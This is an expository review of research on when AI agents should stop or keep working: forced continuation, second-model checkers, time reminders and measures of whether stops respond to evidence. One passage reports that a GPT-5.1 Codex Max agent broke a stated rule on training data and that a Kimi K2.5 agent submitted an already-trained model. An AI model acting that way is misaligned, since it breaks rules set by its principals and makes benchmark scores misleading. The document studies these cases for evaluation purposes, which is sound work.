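Among agents in the same harness, those that worked longer tended to score higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could raise their scores. But this correlation doesn't show that working longer improves scores, since a more skilled agent may both work longer and train better models. The table also includes an exception: GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked longest at the high reasoning setting but scored lower than at medium. Rank and colleagues think the longer reasoning filled its context more often,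 forcing the harness to replace earlier parts of the conversation with summaries. Although they chose the reasoning settings themselves, a setting affects every decision the agent makes, so comparing settings doesn't isolate the effect of time either.

In one of their runs, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a model to write short Python functions. After the first successful round of training, the model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems. The agent could have stopped there, but with 48 minutes left it trained the model again on more examples, which raised the score by 8.6 percentage points, to 37.3%. This is a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often late work leads to such gains.

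The operators of the PostTrainBench leaderboard later told GPT-5.5 manually to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up, according to a leaderboard note quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This is only the treatment half of a forced-continuation experiment. To measure what continuing added, an evaluator would also need to score the model being trained at each point where the agent tried to stop. GPT-5.5's result isn't directly comparable with those of agents that ended their own runs, because the operators made part of the stopping decision for it.

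Kirgis and colleagues saw agents stop early in much longer projects. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked them to write papers good enough for a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model calls, a separate allowance for GPUs, and a five-day deadline, which the researchers later extended to six days. The agents could check their spending and remaining time, and the researchers encouraged them in the instructions to use what was left.

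The agent on the personas project spent just over a third of the money available for model calls, and the other agent spent about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

An unspent budget doesn't by itself show that an agent stopped too early. If another $1,000 of model calls wouldn't have improved the paper, the agent was right to save the money. But these users had already said they wanted the agents to spend the money, and the papers fell short of the required standard in the agents' own reviews. The agents had good reason to believe that they hadn't finished and that further work was worth paying for, provided they could find something useful to do.

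The 24-hour extension provides some evidence on whether they could. Both agents had handed in drafts and listed what they would do with more time, so the researchers let them continue. The personas agent tested a new method for nine hours on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and finished. The other agent revised its draft and submitted it with two hours left, although its own reviewer still rated it a "Weak Reject". The original papers' authors then scored the two submissions 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

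This is close to forced continuation, but the human experts didn't score the drafts from before the extension, and no copies of the agents stopped at the original deadline for comparison. The researchers also asked both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The final rejections show that one more day wasn't enough, but not how much it helped. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have led the agents to a positive result, because they had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never started afresh. If so, the agents did the damage when they gave up on those ideas, days before they declared the projects complete.

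### What kind of extra work helps

An agent that has to continue can think more, look for new information or run more tests. It can also repeat itself, as GPT-5.4 did in PushBench when the harness did not let it finish. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (Lyu, Huang et al., 2026) measured which kinds of work repair failed code, using 194 incorrect short functions and 126 incorrect patches for real software projects. An agent running on Qwen3-14B had submitted the patches as its final answers, so in each of those cases it had stopped with the work unfinished.

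From every failed result, the experimenters created eight copies, one for each combination of three resources:

- Computation: the model writes an analysis and a repair plan of up to 2,048 tokens, without using any tools.
- Information: the model receives a text about the task, such as a description of what the code must do.
- Feedback: the model receives a report from running its current code against tests it is allowed to see.

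Each copy then made one final revision under the same conditions, and the experimenters scored the result with tests that the model hadn't seen. Because all eight copies started from the same failed work, differences between them can't come from some tasks being easier than others.

The effect of a resource may depend on what else the model has. A plan is less useful, for instance, if a test report already reveals the fault. Lyu and colleagues therefore averaged the effect of each resource over every combination of the other two. For computation, this is

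effect of C = ¼ · Σ [q(1, i, f) − q(0, i, f)]

The sum runs over the four combinations of information (i) and feedback (f), each absent (0) or present (1). q is the average score of the revisions, and its first argument is 1 if the model wrote a plan and 0 if it didn't.

For the software projects, the score is the percentage of hidden target tests that the patch passes, or zero if the patch breaks something that worked before. The effects below are in percentage points.

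| Model making the revision | Score with nothing added | Effect of a plan | Effect of test feedback | Effect of retrieved code | Effect of a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.6 | +3.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.8 | +3.4 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 42.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +10.3 |

The first column shows the result of continuing for one revision without help. Qwen3-14B, which had written the patches, repaired almost none of them, while GPT-5.6 passed 42.3% of the target tests starting from the same failures. An evaluator who judged Qwen's stops by what GPT-5.6 could do next would call many of them premature, even though Qwen would have gained almost nothing from another attempt.

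Every model did better with a specification that stated both where the code needed to change and what it had to do instead. Stating only the location had no clear effect, and stating only the required behaviour added between 1.3 and 4.7 points. Code that a search tool retrieved from the project didn't help. A model that has misunderstood the task can reread its code or rerun its tests many times without discovering the misunderstanding. In the leap-year example, one sentence about the year 2100 would help the agent more than rerunning tests that don't cover that year.

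Extra thinking helped the stronger models less. On the short functions, a plan raised the score by 13.1 points for Qwen3-4B, 5.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 1 or less for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra information, in the form of a specification, still raised GPT-5.6's score by 6.4 points. The experimenters also gave two of the models an irrelevant text of the same length, which didn't improve their scores, so the benefit came from the specification's content.

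A real agent might not gain as much by searching longer, because the writer of the specifications had access to the correct fixes. The results show how much the right information would help if the agent could get it. Sometimes the user has that information, and then stopping to ask a question could be better than submitting or continuing alone.

Lyu and colleagues also let four models choose one resource or none. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for test feedback in 95% to 100% of cases. On the short functions, their choices raised the score by 2.9 to 6.4 points less than a random choice among the three resources would have. Similarly, coding agents mostly run more tests after their tests pass. An agent forced to continue still decides what to do next, so a small gain may reflect a poor choice.

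The experiment covers only failed work and a single revision, so it can't show how often another revision would break a correct patch. Lyu and colleagues also note that feedback may matter more in a longer loop, where an agent can use test results to decide when to stop.

### Continuing one session or starting again

When an agent stops with time left, the harness can also use that time for a new attempt. Brilliantov and colleagues used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to compare these options on 29 Kaggle competitions, giving each method 24 hours on one A100 GPU. In their harness, Malena, the agent works in a single session. Whenever it ends its turn early, the harness sends it the remaining time and a prompt to continue.

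The alternative was a series of attempts of up to six hours each, in which the agent explored the data and then ran one full version of its solution. Each attempt either started from scratch or improved on an earlier one. Brilliantov and colleagues compared each result with the competition's human leaderboard. A score of 69 means the submission beat 69% of the human entries.

| How the agent used the 24 hours | Submission chosen by its own validation score | Best submission in hindsight | Difference |
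|---|---|---|---|
| One session, resumed after every stop | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Each attempt improves the latest one | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt improves the best-scoring one | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts balance promising and little-explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |

When the best submission was picked in hindsight, the single session and the independent attempts did almost equally well. The single session did better in practice because the agent chose more accurately among its own submissions. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is likely because the agent could check all of them against the same held-back data, whereas each independent attempt set aside its own data, so their scores weren't comparable. They didn't test this explanation. A harness that lets an agent keep earlier results therefore also has to help it recognise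 the best one.

The single session also won medals more often than each of the four alternatives, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points, and all four differences were statistically significant. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of refusing to let the agent stop. The instructions for the shorter attempts forbade further heavy training once a full run had succeeded and required a written account of the solution. The single session had neither rule, and it had extra tools for managing its work. These differences could account for some of its advantage.

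The advantage also depended on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model in that comparison, the single session beat a smaller percentage of human entries than independent attempts did, by 4.0 percentage points on average, though it won more medals. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that weaker models may use their freedom less well, or that Gemma's shorter context may have caused it to lose important details in a long session.

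Even for GLM 5.2, most of the improvement came early. In a related comparison on 30 competitions, the quality of the best submission rose quickly and levelled off after about five to ten hours, with occasional jumps later. A day on the GPU costs between $24 and $85, so continuing from hour 10 to hour 24 costs roughly $14 to $50, excluding the cost of tokens. Someone competing for prize money might pay that for the chance of a late jump, but a user who only needs a reasonable model would probably do better to stop at hour 10.

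Brilliantov and colleagues also effectively disabled an early-stopping rule in Arbor, another research harness. The rule normally ends a run after eight consecutive expansions of Arbor's list of ideas without an improvement. Arbor won a medal in 50.0% of competitions with the rule (95% confidence interval 0% to 100%) and 43.8% without it (25% to 75%). The experiment was far too small to show whether the rule stopped Arbor too soon.

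### Reminding the agent of the time

An agent may stop early because it misjudges how much time it has left. To test this, Brilliantov and colleagues added automatic messages to the single session showing the elapsed time after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the 24 hours. The harness still prompted the agent to continue whenever it tried to stop.

The reminders lowered the share of attempts that won a medal from 59.4% to 48.9% (95% confidence interval for the loss, 3.7 to 17.9 percentage points). Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the unexpected messages may have distracted the agent. Messages that urged the agent to use its hardware more fully seemed to do further harm. In a 12-hour experiment on 14 competitions where the agent already received time reminders, these messages lowered its average position by another 7.8 percentage points.

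Yet the agent did need to know how much time was left. It already had a tool that reported this and the state of the hardware on request. Without this tool and the tools for running jobs in the background, it won medals in 50.6% of attempts. Removing only the background-job tools didn't lower its medal rate, so most of the drop probably came from not being able to check the time.

Gao and Peng's reminders seemed to help coding agents, but those agents worked under a tight limit on turns. In a 24-hour session, the agent could look up the time itself and rarely had to hurry. A reminder can therefore help an agent finish in time without making it use a long budget well.

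### Letting a second model decide whether the agent may stop

Refusing every stop wastes money on agents that have already finished. A harness can refuse more selectively by having a second model check the work against the goal whenever the agent tries to finish. If the second model judges that the goal is unmet, the harness sends the agent back to work, usually with the reasons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a goal mode that works this way.

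The benefit depends on how often the second model is wrong. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 agents stopped with a correct patch. Suppose a check costs $0.05, each patch sent back leads to another $1 of work, and the agent then submits its latest patch without another check. A good checker sends back 10% of the correct patches and 60% of the wrong ones. An overcautious checker also sends back 60% of the wrong patches, but it sends back 59% of the correct ones, like the judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

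| Which agents continue | Net gain in successes | Value of the gain per run at $20 a success | Extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.0 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Those refused by the good checker | 3.2 | $0.64 | $0.30 |
| Those refused by the overcautious checker | 1.2 | $0.25 | $0.64 |

The calculation assumes that the refused patches are as easy to repair or break as the others. Continuing becomes worthwhile with the good checker because the money goes mainly to agents that still have something to fix. With the overcautious checker, continuing costs more than the extra successes are worth.

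Kirgis and colleagues' projects show how much the choice of reviewer matters. The reviewer built into their harness never accepted a paper in 15 rounds of revision. If the harness had required its approval, the agents would have worked until their budgets ran out. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a separate AI tool, recommended accepting early drafts, so the agents could have stopped much sooner if the harness had required that tool's approval instead. The human experts rejected the final papers, which supports the stricter reviewer's judgment. But both papers were poor, so the results don't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

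In a later run, Kirgis and colleagues gave the project on tabular data to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the paper, and the harness restarted the agent with that review. The review could guide the extra work, but the work ended only when the money or time ran out.

This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to test one at a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its paper had many of the same faults as the earlier ones. Restarting the agent solved the problem of unspent money, but the agent still didn't spend the money well. This was a single run with a different model and harness, so it can't show what the restarts themselves contributed.

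Continuing after repeated failures may also lead an agent to break the rules. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. In another run, Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train its model and finally submitted one that the developer had already trained. Neither agent was ordered to continue, but a harness that repeatedly prevents a struggling agent from stopping could create similar situations. An evaluator who looks only at the final score might count a result obtained by cheating as a benefit of continuing. To guard against this, PostTrainBench has a language model inspect each run for cheating and gives flagged runs only the score of the untrained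 model.

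## Testing what evidence an agent's stop responds to

An agent can stop at a good time without responding to its evidence. Suppose two agents are looking up a fact with a broken search tool, and each may take at most eight actions. The first answers from memory after five useless results in a row. The second answers from memory on its last allowed action, whatever it has found. They succeed equally often, because the extra searches turn up nothing. If the user raises the limit to 16 actions, the first agent still answers on its sixth action, but the second makes eight more useless searches than before.

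An evaluator can't distinguish these agents by their success rates under a single time limit. The evaluator has to change either the evidence or the deadline while keeping the other the same.

### A search tool that fails on schedule

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes an experiment that does both. Agents answer HotpotQA questions, and for each one they can search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish with an answer. They get eight actions per question, and an unanswered question counts as wrong.

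The experimenters decide when the tool fails, meaning that it returns a paragraph that belongs to a different question. Every question runs under six schedules: the tool always works, always fails, fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers, or works twice and then fails for good. No simple rule does well on all six, because an agent that stops using the tool after one bad result misses the recoveries, and one that never stops wastes its whole budget when the tool always fails.

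After each result, the experimenters record three things:

- Judgment: they copy the conversation and ask the agent, on the copy, whether the latest result was useful. They then discard the copy, so the question can't influence the run.
- Beliefs: on another copy, they ask for the agent's chance of being right if it continues and if it answers now.
- Action: they note whether the agent answers or searches again.

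For three small models, they also forced answers by copying the run at each decision and telling the agent to answer there. With all these records, an evaluator can tell whether an agent that searches too long misjudged the results, expected too much from further searching, or failed to act on its own conclusions.

### Comparing stops at the same step

An obvious test is whether the agent answers more often after many failed results than after few. The experimenters had planned to use an index of this kind:

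I = h(4 or 5) − h(1 or 2)

Here h is the probability that the agent answers after the given number of failed results in a row. If the tool fails from the start, five failures also mean that five steps have passed. An agent that always answers at its sixth action, for example, never answers after one, two or four failures and always answers after five, so h(4 or 5) is 0.5 and I is +0.5. This makes the agent seem to respond to failures, although its stop depends only on the number of steps.

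The time-matched contrast, Δ, removes this problem by comparing decisions at the same step. In group A, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In group B, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. (The most recent useful result in group B can't be the very first, so that the two groups differ by more than one result.) The contrast is

Δ = Σ w(t) · [a(t) − b(t)] / Σ w(t), with w(t) = A(t) · B(t) / [A(t) + B(t)]

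- t is the number of results so far, from 3 to 6.
- a(t) and b(t) are the shares of groups A and B that answer at that point.
- A(t) and B(t) are the numbers of decisions in each group.

The sum leaves out the last action, because an agent that has waited until then must answer or fail. In the invented example below, one agent decides when to stop based on how long it has run, and the other based on its evidence.

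| Results so far | Group | Decisions | Clock agent answers | Evidence agent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, all useless | 60 | 6 (10%) | 12 (20%) |
| 4 | B, one useful earlier | 30 | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| 6 | A, all useless | 40 | 16 (40%) | 24 (60%) |
| 6 | B, one useful earlier | 40 | 16 (40%) | 8 (20%) |

Both steps have a weight of 20. The clock agent's differences are zero at both steps, so its Δ is 0. The evidence agent's differences are 0.10 and 0.40, so its Δ is 0.25. Ignoring the step would give the wrong result even for the clock agent, which answers in 22% of all group A decisions and 27% of all group B decisions. The difference arises only because more of the group B decisions come late.

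The experimenters checked both measures on simulated agents whose rules they knew.

| Simulated agent | I | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at action 6 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Answers on its last action | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grows more likely to answer as time passes | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Answers after 3 useless results in a row | +0.39 | +1.00 |
| Answers after 5 useless results in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Answers after 7 useless results in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 |

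An agent that waits for seven useless results, as in the last row, responds to its evidence too late for Δ to detect. A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that found a useful paragraph earlier may have good reason to answer. The experimenters therefore also estimated the effect of the useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. In the three small models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so their stops weren't a response to the failures by this measure either.

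### Agents that recognise failure and keep searching

The agents could usually tell useful results from useless ones. Every model whose judgments the experimenters recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When they first saw a paragraph with a needed fact, most models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

The models rarely acted on these judgments. With a tool that always failed, Qwen3-8B gave five judgments of "useless" in a row on 292 questions and then answered only one of them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122, and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, but when the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. The forced answers come from separate runs on the same questions, but the comparison is fair because the harness changes nothing in those runs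 until it forces the answer.

For the small models, the experimenters could compare both outcomes from the same point, the first time the agent had judged five results in a row useless.

| Model | Right if forced to answer | Right if left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 1.3% |

Continuing also took about 2.5 more tool calls, and the continuation value was lower than the value of answering even if calls were free. However, two features of the experiment favour stopping. No tool in this comparison recovered after five failures, and the questions are about public facts, which a model may remember from training. An agent that needs a figure from a user's private files would gain nothing by answering from memory.

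Mistaken beliefs explain only part of the behaviour. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

### Changing what the agent knows

The agents may have kept searching because nobody had told them that they could guess, that their actions were limited, or that searching had a price. The experimenters tested these explanations by adding to the prompt or changing the harness:

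- Permission: the prompt allows the agent to answer from its own knowledge.
- Budget: the prompt also gives the limit of eight actions, shows how many remain, and warns that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- Price: in addition to the budget, each tool call costs 0.05 points and a correct answer earns 1.
- Stated rule: in addition to permission, the prompt tells the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.
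- Running count: the harness shows the agent its latest judgment and how many useless results it has had in a row, and asks it to weigh continuing against answering.
- Enforced rule: after five useless judgments in a row, the harness leaves the agent no action except answering.

The table gives the average success rate over the six schedules, with Δ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
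|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Price | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Stated rule | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
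| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | Not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but not at better moments. When the tool was set to start working after three failures, it answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. The other two small models hardly changed.

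Stating the rule in words only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their own judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, also followed it partly. Its success rate rose from 51.8% to 56.1% when the rule was stated and to 61.1% when the harness enforced it.

The penalty for each call should have made early answers even more attractive. For Qwen3-8B after five useless results, a forced answer is worth about 0.15 points on average, while continuing is worth 0.013 points minus about 0.125 for the extra calls, a net loss of 0.11. Yet the small models still gave 53% to 86% of their answers on the last action when the tool always failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the penalty, answering nearly every question and reaching 66.3%. This was higher than under the enforced rule, though part of the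 lead came from fewer formatting errors in the runs with a penalty. It did not answer more often when the tool had failed for longer, so it had become more likely to answer in general.

The running count tested whether the agents had simply lost track. With the count, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule, but its Δ fell to −0.24. The model succeeded more often because it answered early regardless of the count.

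### Moving the deadline

When the budget was stated, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about as often as they did under the enforced rule. The experimenters then doubled the limit to 16 actions. The table shows the results when the tool always failed. The answering action is the median over the questions the agent answered.

| Model and condition | Answering action, limit 8 | Answering action, limit 16 | Tool calls per question, limit 8 | Tool calls per question, limit 16 |
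|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, budget | 8 | 16 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, budget | 8 | 16 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, budget | 8 | 16 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, budget | 6 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The small models moved their answers from the old deadline to the new one, making about twice as many calls without succeeding more often. This shows that their stops responded to the deadline, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong to wait. If calls are free and the deadline is certain, an agent loses nothing by searching until the end, and a failing tool might recover. Waiting becomes an overrun once calls have a price, and the small models also waited when they were given a price.

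The choice of measure matters with real agents too. When Qwen3-32B was told its budget, it mostly timed its answer by the number of actions it had taken, answering around the sixth. Its Δ was 0.00, meaning that at a given step it answered as often when it had seen something useful as when it hadn't. Yet its I, which the experimenters had predicted would stay near zero, rose to +0.32. Judged by I alone, the model would seem to have learned to respond to failures.

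### Making the harness act on the agent's judgment

The harness produces the positive Δ under the enforced rule, so that Δ is not evidence about the agent. The rule also raised success rates, which are more informative, by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of this gain came from making the agents answer at all. As a control, the experimenters gave the rule "useless" verdicts as often as the agent did, but at random steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random verdicts alone raised success from 19.2% to 22.6%, and the agent's real judgments added only another 1.1 points. Real judgments added 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. A simple program that counted the words a paragraph shared with the question did about as well as the agents' judgments, probably because an off-topic paragraph is easy to spot.

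The experimenters therefore also used failing results that were on topic. The small models and Qwen3-32B recognised these less reliably, calling 84% to 97% of them useless. But even after judging five in a row useless, they answered only 2% to 23% of questions. The main results also held on 300 new questions and on a set of claims to verify.

A fixed threshold can make an agent stop too soon. The experimenters had chosen a threshold of five for schedules in which the tool recovered within three failures. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%. An agent that weighed its evidence properly would consider how often such tools recover as well as how many useless results it had received.

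### Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on its evidence. The experimenters hadn't saved its judgments after each result, so they compared how often it answered when a tool had failed from the start and when a tool had failed only from the third result on, again at the same step. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 12 percentage points more often after the longer failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 18). Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 2 points less often.

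Claude Sonnet 5 still often searched too long. In a separate run with an always-failing tool, the enforced rule ended the search on 65 of 100 questions. Without enforcement, the model used up its budget on 29 of those 65. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with this tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain over all six schedules, 2.2 points, wasn't statistically significant. The experimenters hadn't planned the comparison that makes this model an exception, so it needs repeating on more questions.

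More reasoning didn't have the same effect on Qwen3-32B. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 97% of questions when the tool always failed, up from 11% with the mode off. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any real result.

### Scoring every stop in a medical interview

The time-matched contrast shows what a stop responds to, but not which stop would have been best. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured the success rate of every possible stop in simulated medical interviews. One model plays a doctor and asks 20 questions, and another plays the patient. The agent under test reads the interview one question at a time and decides when there is enough information for a diagnosis. After each question, an outside model, Llama-3.1-8B, produces 50 diagnoses from the interview so far. The success rate of stopping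 there is the share of these diagnoses that match the known illness.

The agent under test doesn't choose the questions, so the interview continues the same way whether or not the agent would have stopped. Later stops are therefore as easy to score as earlier ones, which isn't true of a coding run that has ended.

Liu and colleagues compared each agent with a rule that asks the same number of questions on average but stops without regard to the patient's answers. An agent can beat this rule only by asking more questions in the interviews that need them. The original Qwen2.5-3B model and a version with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the rule on familiar kinds of cases, and worse than it on skin diseases, which weren't in the training data. In three example interviews, the fine-tuned version simply grew more likely to stop as the interview got longer.

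The CaRT training method uses pairs of equally long interviews, so the model can't use length to tell whether to stop. In one interview, the last question brings out the decisive symptom, and the model learns to stop. In the other, a different last question leaves the diagnosis unclear, and the model learns to continue. The trained model beat the fixed rule on both sets of cases.

Such pairs can also serve as a test, because a model that decides by length makes the same decision on both interviews and is right half the time. On 51 interviews and their altered copies, the original model was right 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 84.9%, but only to 66.3% when the model also learned to write out its reasons first, as in the full method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without reasons had partly adapted to this kind of example, since it no longer did better when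 they trained a new classifier on the models' internal representations.

They also measured how often the agent stopped at the "optimal termination point", the first question that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Stopping there is not always best. If the sixth question raises the success rate from 10% to 65% and three more would raise it to 90%, stopping after the sixth counts as optimal, although most patients would gladly answer three more. Only 51 of the 261 interviews had a jump of at least 50 points.

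The outside model can show whether an interview contains enough information for Llama-3.1-8B to make the diagnosis. A better diagnostician might need fewer questions, and an agent that had to make the diagnosis itself might need more. Liu and colleagues also removed interviews in which the success rate never reached 10%, so their results don't show whether an agent would notice that its questions weren't helping.

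### Comparing an action with the agent's own later choice

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can still test whether more thinking would have changed the agent's decision. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) did this for the reasoning that an agent writes before each action. Stopping here means acting without further thought, and the task continues afterward. The agents bought products in WebShop, an imitation online shop, or carried out experiments in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation.

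They recorded the full reasoning before each action, cut it after every 16 tokens, and had the model choose an action from each shortened version. An early action counts as correct if it matches the action the model chose after its full reasoning. From these records they trained StreamStop, a small controller that reads the reasoning as it appears and decides when the agent should act. The controller maximises

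γ^t · y

where t is the number of 16-token pieces read, y is 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, and γ, a number just below 1, sets the price of waiting. With γ = 0.99, reading ten more pieces shrinks the reward to 90% of what it was. If the current action has an 80% chance of matching, those 160 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance to at least 88.5%.

StreamStop adjusted to the penalty for waiting, unlike the small models that were given a penalty in their prompt. As γ rose from 0.98 to 0.995, which reduces that penalty, Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning in WebShop grew from 2,675 to 4,540 tokens per task. The table compares StreamStop at γ = 0.99 with full reasoning and with the fixed token limit that used the most tokens. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the reasoning tokens per task.

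| Environment and model | Full reasoning | StreamStop | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0%, 5,945 | 42.8%, 3,464 | 39.0%, 3,348 |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5%, 5,374 | 36.3%, 3,263 | 31.5%, 1,897 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1%, 45,380 | 49.2%, 21,665 | 49.0%, 14,628 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1%, 10,980 | 46.1%, 8,977 | 45.4%, 6,500 |

StreamStop and the fixed limit used similar numbers of tokens only in the first row, where StreamStop's completion rate was 3.8 points higher. With the same model in ScienceWorld, the fixed limit did as well as StreamStop with a third fewer tokens.

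Oh and Lee also tested whether the controller used the content of the reasoning or just its length. They trained a version that saw only progress information, such as the number of tokens so far. With Qwen3.8-27B in WebShop, the full controller's actions matched 98.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the restricted version at the same average length. In ScienceWorld, reading the content made almost no difference (91.6% with it and 90.8% without).

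A match shows that the extra reasoning wouldn't have changed the action, but the action may still be wrong. With full reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B failed 57% of the shopping tasks, and a controller that always matched it would repeat those failures. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training only on actions from successful tasks, though a successful run can include wasteful steps. The standard also penalises an agent for acting on a good idea that it would have abandoned after more reasoning.

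### Marking the step where the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators can also define in advance what an agent must have seen before it has good reason to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks in deliberately blocked environments, for instance with a read-only source folder. For that case, their rule requires that the agent has tried to edit a file and been refused, and has then either checked who owns the file or tried to change its permissions and been refused again. A program marks the first step at which the run meets the rule.

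Across eight frontier models, 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help reached this point, on average within about the first eight steps. Even so, 33.5% of the runs continued until they had used all 80 steps.

This standard applies equally to every agent and doesn't rely on agents' reports of their own judgments. But a refused edit in the record doesn't show that the agent understood what the refusal meant, so the standard can't separate a failure to recognise the evidence from a failure to act on it. The standard also reflects the evaluators' view of how many checks are reasonable. They included faults that disappear on a second or third try to avoid rewarding agents that stop at the first error.

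## Judging whether agents give up on hopeless tasks in time

*Knowing When to Stop* used blocked repair tasks that were designed to be hopeless. Most tasks that defeat an agent aren't designed that way, so evaluators have to establish that a task was hopeless, and for whom, before they can judge whether an agent gave up in time.

### Impossible, underspecified or too hard

Suppose a coding agent fails to repair the leap-year bug. It may have failed for one of three reasons:

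- The task is impossible. For example, two required tests demand opposite answers for the year 2100, so no patch can pass both.
- The task lacks information. The program has to follow a company's own calendar, which only the user has.
- The task is too hard for this agent. A stronger model, a larger budget or a second attempt might succeed.

Evaluators usually know when a task is impossible or lacks information, because they created the obstacle. No agent can remove it by working longer, so every agent should stop once it has seen the evidence and either report the problem or ask the user. People can still disagree about how many checks an agent should make first, but not about how the run should end.

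A task that is merely too hard has no such label, because whether it is hopeless depends on the model, the harness, the budget and luck. If an evaluator resumes 20 copies of a run from the same checkpoint and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If a success is worth $20, a 14% chance of one is worth $2.80, so an agent that needs to spend another $1 to finish might be right to continue.

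Many experiments on giving up label a run by how it ended, because any benchmark already records whether a run succeeded. This means a run is labeled hopeless even when the agent could have succeeded but was unlucky.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

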